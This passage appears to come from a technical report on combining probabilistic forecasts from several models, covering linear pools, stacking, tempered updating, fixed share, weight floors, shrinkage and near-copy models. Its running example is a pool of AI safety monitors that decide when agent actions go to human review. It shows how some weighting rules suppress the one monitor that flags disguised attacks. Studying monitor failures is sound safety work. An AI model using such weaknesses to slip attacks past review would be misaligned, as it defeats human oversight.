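pool's score = average of the members' scores − average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the pool's

Suppose forecaster K gives an event a probability of 0.6, forecaster L gives it 0.9, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The pool's forecast is 0.75. Each forecaster is 0.15 away from it, so the second term, the spread, is 0.15², or 0.0225. The pool's score is 0.085 − 0.0225, or 0.0625.

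The spread can't be negative, so the pool never does worse than its average member. But L alone would have scored 0.01. On a single yes-or-no question, the pool can't beat the member closest to the truth, because the outcome is always at one end of the scale and the average lies somewhere between the forecasts. (Forecasts of a quantity such as GDP growth are different, since one can be too high and another too low.)

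Over many questions, the pool can beat every member if different members do best on different questions. Suppose forecasters K and L predict two events that both happen. K gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and L gave them 0.4 and 0.9. Each forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.185, but the pooled forecast was 0.65 both times, for an error of 0.1225.

For two forecasters, the rule also shows exactly when averaging beats the better one:

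average squared difference between their forecasts > 2 × the gap between their Brier scores

If K and L score 0.15 and 0.17, their forecasts must typically differ by more than 0.20. If they score 0.15 and 0.25, their forecasts must typically differ by more than 0.45, which is a lot for two forecasters answering the same questions.

With weights w and 1 − w, the spread is w(1 − w) times the squared difference between the forecasts. At a weight of 0.98, the spread is less than a tenth of its value at equal weights. Weight collapse therefore removes the worse forecaster's errors, but it also removes nearly all the benefit of disagreement.

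Douven warns that the rule doesn't show that a firm should look for forecasters who disagree more, because changing a forecast changes both terms. If K had said 0.1 instead of 0.6, the spread would have risen from 0.0225 to 0.16, but the pool's score would have gone from 0.0625 to 0.25, which is much worse.

### Similar forecasters can still beat the best one

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The three models therefore count as about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula for the effective number of votes. Spiro concludes that asking all three is barely more informative than asking one.

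However, the published figures imply that averaging would have helped. The models' Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, with an average of 0.175. Based on these scores, the correlations and each model's average bias, an equal-weight pool would have scored about 0.150, 7% better than Claude, the best of the three. The spread was about 0.026, which is larger than Claude's 0.014 advantage over the average model.

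The correlation between the forecasters' errors makes them look more redundant than they are, because part of every forecaster's error comes from chance. If an event has a true probability of 0.5, two perfect forecasters will both forecast 0.5 and both be off by 0.5 in the same direction. Their errors match exactly, but a better forecaster could not have avoided them.

These were older models without access to search, and Spiro suspected they had already seen the answers to 27% of the questions. The calculation still shows that a high error correlation isn't enough to tell whether averaging is worthwhile.

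### How to spend five forecasts

A firm that can afford five forecasts per question could ask its best model five times or spread the forecasts over several models. Aitchison and colleagues compared these options on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. All five models received the same kind of background research.

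With at most three forecasts from any one model, there are 101 ways to spend the five. The best one used four models: two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and looked for the best remaining combination. Their scale gives 0 points for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight:

| Model removed | Points lost |
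|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other. Bayesian model averaging and Hedge would have given Grok no extra weight for being different.

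Because each model could supply at most three of the five forecasts, the test never included a case where all five came from one model. A second test without this limit varied the weights of three models continuously, and the best mix gave the specially trained model 0.56, Gemini 0.26 and GPT-5 0.18. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

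These results all come from 113 questions in one tournament. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They gave no confidence intervals and treat the order in the table as more reliable than the exact numbers, but with so few questions, even the order could be partly luck.

### Pairs of weaker forecasters

Peng and colleagues ran a much larger test with forecasts from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They set aside the strongest forecaster in each group and tried every pair of the others, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They learned the weights on half the questions and scored the pairs on the other half.

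| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest forecaster | Pairs that did at least as well as both their members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Log-odds pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learned linear weights did far better than equal ones, so giving more weight to better forecasters helps in some pools. Using more than two models helped little. With learned linear weights, 11 of the 16 groups contained a successful pair, 12 a successful set of three, and 11 a successful set of four or of five.

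Peng and colleagues used scores on the test questions to identify both the strongest forecaster and the eligible weaker ones. This makes the strongest forecaster harder to beat, because its score probably includes some good luck. But a group counts as a success if any one of its eligible pairs wins, and the largest group had 136 of them. A firm has to choose its pair in advance, so the 28.1% is a better guide to its chances than the 11 out of 16 groups.

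Much of the advantage of learned weights may also come from rescaling. The weights didn't have to sum to one, and in groups of older models they often summed to much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, for example, had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, so if both gave an event a probability of 0.5, their combined forecast was 0.34. Lowering the forecasts corrects a tendency to expect too many events to happen, which Spiro found in all three models in that study. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. In groups of newer models, the sums were usually close to one and the gains were smaller.

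Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker forecaster separately to check whether rescaling alone could explain the result. The best of these matched the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. So combining forecasters seems to help beyond rescaling, although each group had many more pairs than single forecasters, which gave pairs more chances to do well by luck.

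Random splitting also helps the learned weights, because the two halves cover the same period and can contain different parts of the same compound question. A firm that learns its weights from last year's questions doesn't have this advantage. But these pairs never included the strongest forecaster, and a firm with access to that forecaster could add it to the pool.

### Does a learned combination just pick the best model?

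A combination with learned weights might pick the best model and ignore the rest, in which case pooling would add nothing. Douven tested for this with the 15 language models whose rankings changed so much on uncontaminated questions. To combine their forecasts, he used logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, and a small neural network, which can also learn more complicated patterns. He trained both on 160 older questions and scored them on the 94 uncontaminated ones.

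Logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.241 and the neural network 0.264. Both beat every individual model. The simple mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than the neural network or any individual model did. The models had no access to search, and many of their answers were too extreme, so a method could have improved on them a great deal just by moving every forecast towards 0.5.

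But the learned methods were also better than the simple mean at telling which events would happen. When we pair an event that happened with one that didn't, the simple mean gave the event that happened the higher probability in 49.8% of pairs, no better than chance. Logistic regression did so in 63.3% of pairs and the neural network in 65.7%. Moving every forecast towards 0.5 doesn't change their order, so this part of the gain must come from how the methods combined the models.

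The sizes of the logistic regression's weights were almost uncorrelated with the models' accuracy ranking (−0.075), but had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent each model's errors were. Douven concludes that the method was using the differences between models, not in effect selecting one expert. With only 15 models, though, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

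Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can make sense if two models share a bias, because subtracting one model's forecast from the other's removes some of it. Douven also searched for short formulas that approximate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracted Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converted the difference into a probability. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions. Its forecasts always lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so its score is partly due to avoiding extreme probabilities.

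Negative weights would be hard to accept in a pool of monitors, because an alarm from a monitor with a negative weight would make human review less likely.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists and statisticians have compared ways of combining forecasts for more than fifty years and have repeatedly found that a simple average does as well as more sophisticated methods, or better. This finding is called the "forecast combination puzzle", a name that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces to Stock and Watson in 2004. *Forecast combinations* reports that an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data in the M4 competition, a large contest for forecasting methods. The median of four simple models came sixth overall for forecasts of a single value.

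It is a puzzle because a formula for the best weights has existed since Bates and Granger published it in 1969. Suppose two forecasters have no systematic bias, their errors have variances v₁ and v₂, and the covariance between the errors is c. The combination has the lowest average squared error when the first forecaster's weight is

w₁ = (v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

Suppose K's errors have a standard deviation of 0.40 and L's have 0.42, with a correlation of 0.8. The variances are then 0.160 and 0.176, the covariance is 0.134, and K's best weight is 0.62.

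| Weights of K and L | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.1600 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1513 |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.1503 |

Equal weights get about 90% of the possible improvement over K alone. The firm can get the rest only if it knows the variances and the correlation, which it has to estimate from past questions. If it estimates the correlation at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the formula gives K a weight of 0.74, and the combination is no better than with equal weights. If the estimate is above about 0.95, the formula gives L a negative weight. Some of the negative weights Douven found could have arisen this way, since he estimated 15 weights from only 160 questions.

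By a standard approximation, estimating K's weight from n past questions worsens the score by about 0.15/n on average. The best weights improve the score by only 0.001 over equal weights, so the firm needs about 150 scored questions before estimating the weight is worthwhile. With 15 forecasters, there are 14 weights to estimate, and the loss from estimating them is roughly 14 times as large.

This is the most common explanation of the puzzle. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis showed that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are, and Elliott showed that the possible gain from using the best weights is often too small to make up for estimation error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* adds that Smith and Wallis's explanation works only if the best weights are close to equal. A second explanation is that conditions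 change, so the weights that were best in the past stop being best. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that the forecasting models also contain estimated parameters, and that the uncertainty in these can obscure even large differences between sets of weights.

Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. They estimated only two weights at a time, from at least 500 questions, and in many of their pairs, one forecaster was quite a bit better than the other. Learned weights should do well under those conditions.

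Equal weights should do best when the forecasters are interchangeable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs the same AI forecaster ten times on each question. Each run does its own news searches, so the answers differ. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. These three averages differed by at most 0.0004, whereas the mean beat the median by 0.03 for Douven's 15 different models.

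Alur and colleagues also asked a language model to read all ten forecasts and choose the best. The chosen forecasts scored 0.1191, worse than any of the averages. When the model wrote its own forecast after reading the ten, it scored 0.1168, and they noticed that it gave outliers too much weight. The only version that beat the averages looked for disagreements between the runs, searched for facts that would settle them, and changed the mean only when its confidence was high. It scored 0.1125. Moving the averaged forecast away from 0.5 by a fixed formula helped more, lowering the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The ten runs tended to be too cautious, unlike the models in Douven's test.

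### When one forecaster is far ahead

A combination is most likely to predict worse than its best member when that member is much better than the others. Alur and colleagues combined their system with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. A linear pool with about two thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, better than either. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. There the pool had 0.87 of its weight on the system and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. Errors in estimating the weights apparently hurt the score more than the market price could improve it.

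The clearest result against combining forecasters comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. Fifteen open-weight models each answered 529 Fermi problems roughly 350 times. These problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. The study measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 1,000 is off by one if the truth is 100.

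The typical model repeated most of its error each time it answered the same question, and this repeated error made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore lowered its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the thirty answers had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

When five models were about equally accurate, combining their answers gave 6.6% less error than averaging five answers from a single model. But all five overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and averaging can't remove an error that every model makes in the same direction.

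The study then tested all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. None was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. That model was off by about 1.6 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for the five similar models. Among mixtures of five models, a mixture's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

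Aitchison and colleagues found the reverse, that the least similar model contributed most. The two results are compatible because Aitchison's five forecasters were within a few points of each other in accuracy, so adding a dissimilar one sacrificed little accuracy. In the Fermi study, every other model was much less accurate than gpt-oss-20b.

The Fermi study gave each member at least a fifth of the weight, so it didn't test whether gpt-oss-20b would have gained from a partner with a weight of, say, 0.05. It also covered only fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off. Larger reasoning models may share more or fewer of their errors on such questions.

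## Which weighting rules keep more than one model in play?

A company can avoid the weight collapse of Bayesian model averaging (BMA) by scoring the combined forecast instead of each model separately, reducing the influence of past losses, or limiting the weights. None of these methods helps much if the models are near-copies, so the company also has to consider how similar they are.

### Stacking

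*Stacking* chooses the weights whose combined forecast scores best on cases with known answers. For three monitors and log loss, it maximizes

(1/n) × Σ ln(w_A·p_A + w_B·p_B + w_C·p_C)

The sum runs over the n scored cases, and each p is the probability that a monitor gave to what happened. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992, and *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* extended it from single-value predictions to whole probability distributions. If a model's parameters were fitted to the same cases, stacking scores each case with a version of the model fitted without that case, a step that fixed monitors don't need.

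Stacking does well on the fair coin with two wrong models, which give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. It sets the pool's probability of heads to the share of heads in the record, as long as that share is between 0.2 and 0.8. With 45 heads in 100 tosses, the 0.2 model gets a weight of 0.58 and the pool gives heads 0.45, whereas BMA's odds were a million to one in favor of the 0.2 model. As the tosses accumulate, the weights approach one half each and the pool approaches the true 0.5. Stacking is less reliable on short records. After ten tosses, it has an 11% chance of putting all the weight on one model, although BMA has a 34% chance of giving one model over 99%.

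Stacking gives the code monitor D a weight of 0.58 and the transcript monitor E a weight of 0.42. The weighted combination has a total log loss of 109.7 nats over the 200 cases, compared with 110.7 for equal weights and 151.2 for BMA. Under mild conditions, stacking approaches the best fixed mixture of the models as the record grows, if new cases resemble the old ones.

In one experiment in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, the data came from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4. The eight candidate models were normal distributions whose means were the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian model averaging settled on the model with a mean of 3, while stacking kept a mixture. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had the better average log score except at extremely small sample sizes. Stacking couldn't reproduce the true distribution, because a mixture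 of these models is always wider.

Stacking can still put all the weight on one model. Suppose A has all the weight and the company moves a tiny share to C. The pool's score improves only if the average of p_C/p_A over the record is above one. If A is the true source of the data, the expected value of that ratio is one, so moving weight to C isn't expected to improve the score. In a regression experiment with 15 models, one of which was true, stacking put all the weight on the true model when the sample was large.

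The same ratio shows how stacking would weight the monitors in the earlier test of 990 routine actions and 10 disguised attacks, where BMA gave A essentially all the weight. If each monitor gives every action in a group its typical probability for that group, the average of p_C/p_A is 1.05, which is above 1, so C gets some weight. Stacking gives 0.94 to A, 0.06 to C and nothing to B. This combination does worse than A alone on routine actions and worse than C alone on attacks. With five attacks instead of ten, C would also get no weight.

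With a weight of 0.06 on C, the pool gives a disguised attack a probability of only 0.085, below the cut-off of 0.2 for human review. C's weight is this low because stacking improves the average score, and attacks make up only 1% of the cases. The company can count each attack three times to reflect the harm of missing one. C's weight then rises to 0.32, and the pool gives the attacks a probability of 0.25, which is enough for a review.

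### Separate weights for different kinds of case

If the company can tell code changes from transcripts before it knows the right answer, it can stack the models separately for each kind. D then gets all the weight on code and E gets all the weight on transcripts, so both stay in use, and the total log loss falls from 109.7 nats to 10.3.

Separate weights are unreliable when some kinds of case are rare, because the company has to estimate them from very few examples. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, propose a compromise. They write the weight of model k on cases of kind j as

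w_jk = exp(a_jk) / Σ exp(a_jm)

where the sum runs over all the models m. For each model, they assume that the numbers a_jk for different kinds of case come from a normal distribution with a common mean, and they estimate its spread from the data. A spread of zero gives the same weights everywhere, and a very large one is equivalent to stacking each kind separately. With a spread in between, the weights for a rare kind of case stay close to the common ones unless its few examples strongly suggest otherwise.

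Yao and colleagues find that stacking helps most when different models predict well on different inputs, and a company that combines monitors hopes they will differ in this way. But the weights can depend only on what the company can see in advance. It could give C more weight on everything that looks like a bug fix, but not on disguised attacks alone, because it doesn't know which actions those are.

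### Tempered updating

*Tempered updating* is the BMA update with a learning rate η below one. It multiplies every difference in total loss by η, so 200 cases at η = 0.1 change the weights as much as 20 cases would at η = 1. A, B and C then get weights of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. For the two coin models, 45 heads in 100 tosses gives odds of 4 to 1 at the same η, instead of a million to one.

Tempering is clearly right when the record contains near-duplicates. If the testers wrote ten nearly identical versions of each synthetic attack, and each monitor responded the same way to all ten, setting η = 0.1 would make the ten count as one.

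A smaller fixed η only delays collapse, because A's total lead keeps growing. At η = 0.1, A reaches a weight of 0.9975 after 2,000 cases instead of 200. To prevent collapse, η has to be inversely proportional to the number of cases. With η = 20/t after t cases, the weights depend on the monitors' average losses instead of their totals, so A stays at 0.52 as long as the averages don't change. But 10,000 cases then move the weights no further than 20 would, even if they leave no doubt that A is better.

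A smaller η also weakens the guarantee. For log loss and a linear pool, the limit becomes

L_pool ≤ L_best + ln N/η

For three monitors and η = 0.1, the pool can lose up to 11 nats more than the best monitor, compared with 1.1 nats for BMA. Spread over thousands of cases, this extra loss is small.

Grünwald and van Ommen's Safe Bayesian method learns η from the data by predicting each point from the earlier ones. In their experiment with 51 curves, where BMA had predicted badly, the method chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted very well. It lowers η substantially only when the ordinary Bayesian weights fail to concentrate, and it did about as well as ordinary Bayes when the models were correct. They also tried learning η with Bayes' rule, but this didn't lower η nearly enough.

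At η = 0.4, A would need 383 cases instead of 153 to hold 99% of the weight it shares with B, so the Safe Bayesian method would not keep B in play for long. Grünwald and van Ommen designed the method for predictions judged by squared error, not log loss.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth's *fixed share* rule (1998) begins each update like BMA, then takes a fraction α of every model's weight and divides it equally among the other models. If v_A is A's weight after the Bayesian step, then

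new weight of A = (1 − α) × v_A + α × (1 − v_A)/(N − 1)

With three monitors and α = 0.01, every weight stays between 0.005 and 0.99. The leader's log-weight advantage over any other monitor is therefore at most ln(0.99/0.005), or 5.3 nats, however long the record.

In the running example, A doesn't get close to the 5.3-nat limit, because it gains only 0.03 nats on B per case and the sharing step reverses part of that gain. If the gaps stay constant, the weights settle at about 0.77 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.09 for C.

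If A then becomes worse than B by 0.5 nats per case, and C does no better than A, A loses its majority after four cases. Even a leader with the full advantage of 5.3 nats would lose its majority after about nine. After a record of 1,000 cases, BMA took 60 more to make the same change.

Fixed share also helps with attacks that only C recognizes. If A and B give the first such attack a probability of 0.01 and C gives it 0.9, the pool gives it 0.09, so the company misses it. But if the company later learns that the action was an attack, C's weight rises to 0.89 and the pool gives the next one 0.80. BMA, after 1,000 scored cases, would have missed the first 11 such attacks.

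The guarantee for fixed share follows from the same argument as BMA's, but it covers sequences of models instead of single models. Before any outcomes arrive, a sequence that switches model k times over T cases has a weight of

(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^k × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k)

Fixed share gives each possible sequence of models a starting weight, and the pool's total log loss exceeds a sequence's loss by at most minus the logarithm of that weight. If A is best for 1,000 cases and B for the next 60, fixed share loses at most 17 nats more than someone who switched at exactly the right time, while BMA loses about 30 nats more than that person. If the best model never changes, fixed share can lose about 10 nats more than that model per 1,000 cases, whereas BMA never loses more than 1.1 extra nats in total.

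*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) tested the rule on 21 statistical forecasters that predicted how many hard drives of each model would fail at the storage company Backblaze in each of 34 quarters. BMA finished 3 nats behind the best single forecaster, which is almost exactly ln 21. Fixed share beat that forecaster by 394 to 419 nats, depending on how much weight it redistributed. Following the leader finished 58 nats behind the best forecaster.

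However, equal weights beat the best forecaster by 402 nats, so nearly all of the gain came from mixing the forecasts rather than updating the weights. In a yearly version of the test, equal weights did at least as well as every version of fixed share. Mixing probably helped so much because the individual forecasters were overconfident. The best forecaster's 95% prediction intervals contained 82% of the quarterly outcomes, compared with 91% for equal weights.

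### Floors, caps and shrinkage

A company can also limit the weights directly, by mixing the learned weights with equal ones:

w_A = (1 − ε) × v_A + ε/N

With three monitors and ε = 0.3, every monitor has a weight of at least 0.1, which caps the leader at 0.8. This resembles fixed share, except that the company applies the limits only when it pools the answers, so the underlying Bayesian weights still collapse. B and C therefore still influence the pooled answer, but a failing leader stays at its cap for as long as it would have dominated under BMA.

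A weight floor adds little loss when the monitors are similarly good, because a linear pool's average log loss can't exceed the weighted average of its members' losses. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, that average is 0.308 nats, compared with 0.300 for A alone. A floor can add more loss if it keeps weight on a bad monitor. If C's average loss were 1 nat, the upper bound on the pool's loss would rise to 0.373 nats.

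The table compares the rules in the running example. The last column gives the linear pool's probability for an attack that A and B rate at 0.01 and C rates at 0.9.

| Rule | Weights of A, B and C after 200 cases | A's weight after 10,000 cases | Pool's probability for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.9975, 0.0025, 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 0.52, 0.29, 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
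| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 0.77, 0.14, 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| BMA with a floor of 0.1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Only equal weights bring this attack above the cut-off of 0.2. The other rules could keep C in the pool without letting its alarm trigger a review, which here requires a weight of about 0.21. A floor of 0.22 for each monitor would be enough, and would leave A with at most 0.56. The pool's average log loss would be at most 0.318 nats, which seems acceptable. But a floor that high isn't possible with five or more monitors.

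Researchers who combine forecasts usually constrain the weights to prevent extreme values, not to keep more than one model in play. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) lists the common constraints, such as requiring the weights to sum to one or forbidding negative ones. These still allow one model to have a weight of exactly one. When the goal is to minimize the variance of the combined forecast, imposing both constraints has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances between forecasters, which makes the weights less sensitive to estimation errors.

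*Shrinkage* pulls the estimated weights towards a set of default weights without fixing a strict limit. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, choose the weights separately for each new forecast. One version minimizes

Σ w_i² × (μ_i − m)² + λ × Σ (w_i − s_i)²

where μ_i is forecaster i's current forecast, m is the average forecast and s_i is a default weight. The first part reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average. The second keeps the weights near the defaults, and does so more strongly when λ is large. The defaults normally come from the forecasters' past errors, so the method shrinks towards equal weights only when there is no track record.

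Su and colleagues tested an average of six versions on the M5 competition, in which teams forecast sales of Walmart products. They used 21 days of forecasts to learn the weights and the next seven to test them. These are the results for the 15 highest-ranked teams, on an error scale where lower is better:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Regularized weights | 0.335 |
| Weights from past errors only | 0.343 |
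| Simple average | 0.351 |
| Team with the best recent record | 0.397 |
| Regression with unconstrained weights | 0.935 |

Relying on the team with the best recent record gave 13% more error than a simple average. The regularized weights beat the simple average by 2.3% with five teams and by 6.2% with 50. The unconstrained regression, a form of stacking without the constraints described above, did badly because it estimated 15 weights from only 21 days of data and allowed them to be negative or very large.

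The method beat the simple average by 2.5% to 5.7% on forecasts of the US economy from a survey that professional forecasters join and leave. Methods based only on past errors usually did worse than the simple average.

The first part of the formula would be dangerous in a pool of monitors. Suppose A and B give an action a 0.05 chance of being harmful and C gives it 0.95. With λ = 0, C's weight falls to 0.11 because its estimate is far from the average, and the pooled estimate is 0.15. Equal weights would give 0.35 and trigger a review. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual forecast may reflect valuable private information, and this is partly why they include the track record.

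### Copies and near-copies

Equal weights keep several models in play only if the models are different. Suppose a company runs five copies of monitor A alongside monitors B and C, each with a weight of one seventh. A's answer then gets 71% of the weight. If only C raises an alarm, the pooled probability could be as low as 0.14 even when C assigns a probability of 1, and that may be too low to trigger a review. If the company counted the five copies as one monitor, C's weight would be one third.

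Copies affect BMA too, because five copies together start with five times the weight of one. In the experiment with eight normal distributions, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* added more and more copies of the model with a mean of 4. With 15 observations, the better model, with a mean of 3, leads it by only 1.5 nats on average, so five copies are enough to outweigh the better model. BMA's score got worse as the copies accumulated, while stacking's didn't change because adding a copy doesn't create new mixtures. One remedy for BMA, which the paper credits to George, is to give similar models smaller starting weights.

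Most real pools contain near-copies, such as several models from one company. Suppose k equally accurate monitors have an error correlation of ρ with each other, and their errors are independent of the rest of the pool's. The weights that minimize the variance of the average error then give each of them

1/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

times the weight of an equally accurate independent monitor. The group's combined weight, counted in shares of one independent monitor, is therefore its effective number of votes. Five monitors with a correlation of 0.5 get 1.67 shares between them. In a pool with B and C, the five have a combined weight of 0.45 and B and C have 0.27 each. Exact copies get one share between them.

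Another approach is to choose models that add the most information. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study how to choose k language models for yes-or-no questions when querying all of them would cost too much. Their method starts with the most informative model. At each step, it adds the model whose answers reduce the remaining uncertainty about the correct answer the most, given the answers of the models already chosen. The quantity it maximizes is the *conditional mutual information*,

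I(Y; X_j | X_S)

where Y is the correct answer, X_j is the candidate's answer and X_S is the set of answers from the chosen models. They prove that picking the most accurate models is optimal if the models' errors are independent, so any advantage of another choice comes from correlation.

The test used 12 models and 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from medical exam questions. In one run, the method, which chooses models for their information, picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235b, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing by accuracy would have picked four OpenAI models first. Across all the runs, the method's five models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A third method, which rewarded accuracy and applied a simple penalty for similar answers, added weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

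These gains are small. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9% in the same run, so adding the other four models reduced it by less than one percentage point. On a second set of questions, about general knowledge, the method's error rate was 14.1% with six models but about 17% with all 13. Turkmen and colleagues combined the answers by estimating how likely "yes" was for each possible pattern of answers. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 examples to learn from.

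They also derive a limit on what more models can achieve. If every model is right with probability a and every pair has the same correlation r, the error rate of even the best combination of infinitely many models is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here r isn't the error correlation ρ. It is the correlation between hidden normal variables that determine whether each model makes a mistake. Its average across the medical test was 0.55. With that value and models that are right 80% of the time, the error rate can't fall below 12.8%, however many models the company adds.

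### The cost of poor models

All of these rules can leave too much weight on a poor model, especially when outcomes arrive late. In the earlier example from *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, equal starting weights left half the weight on a poor forecaster until the 96th forecast. Tempering would have made this worse, since it slows the response even after the outcomes arrive.

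The paper's remedy is to replay the Hedge updates on older data before using the combination, so that its starting weights reflect a track record. A company can also choose unequal starting weights from experience. If model i starts with weight w_i, BMA's total log loss is at most that model's loss plus ln(1/w_i). Starting A at 0.9 instead of one third reduces the limit on BMA's extra loss relative to A from 1.1 nats to 0.1. The corresponding limit for a monitor that starts at 0.05 rises to 3 nats.

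The paper combined an existing forecaster that its users couldn't retrain with two methods for correcting its errors, one fixed in advance and one that kept learning from recent errors. Across 28 pairings of dataset and forecaster, the combined forecast ranged from 0.15% less accurate to 11.5% more accurate than the original.

In a test on electricity demand forecasts for seven European zones, the combination reduced the mean squared error in every zone, while using a single correction increased it by as much as 102% where the published forecast was already accurate. But when the combination learned from provisional demand figures and the researchers scored it on the final ones, it reduced the error in only four zones. The corrections had all learned the same bias from the provisional figures, and no non-negative weights that sum to one could remove it.

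Hedge didn't keep the three forecasters in balance in these tests. The original forecaster kept most of the weight where it was strong. Where it was weak, nearly all the weight could move to one of the corrections, and these cases produced the larger gains.
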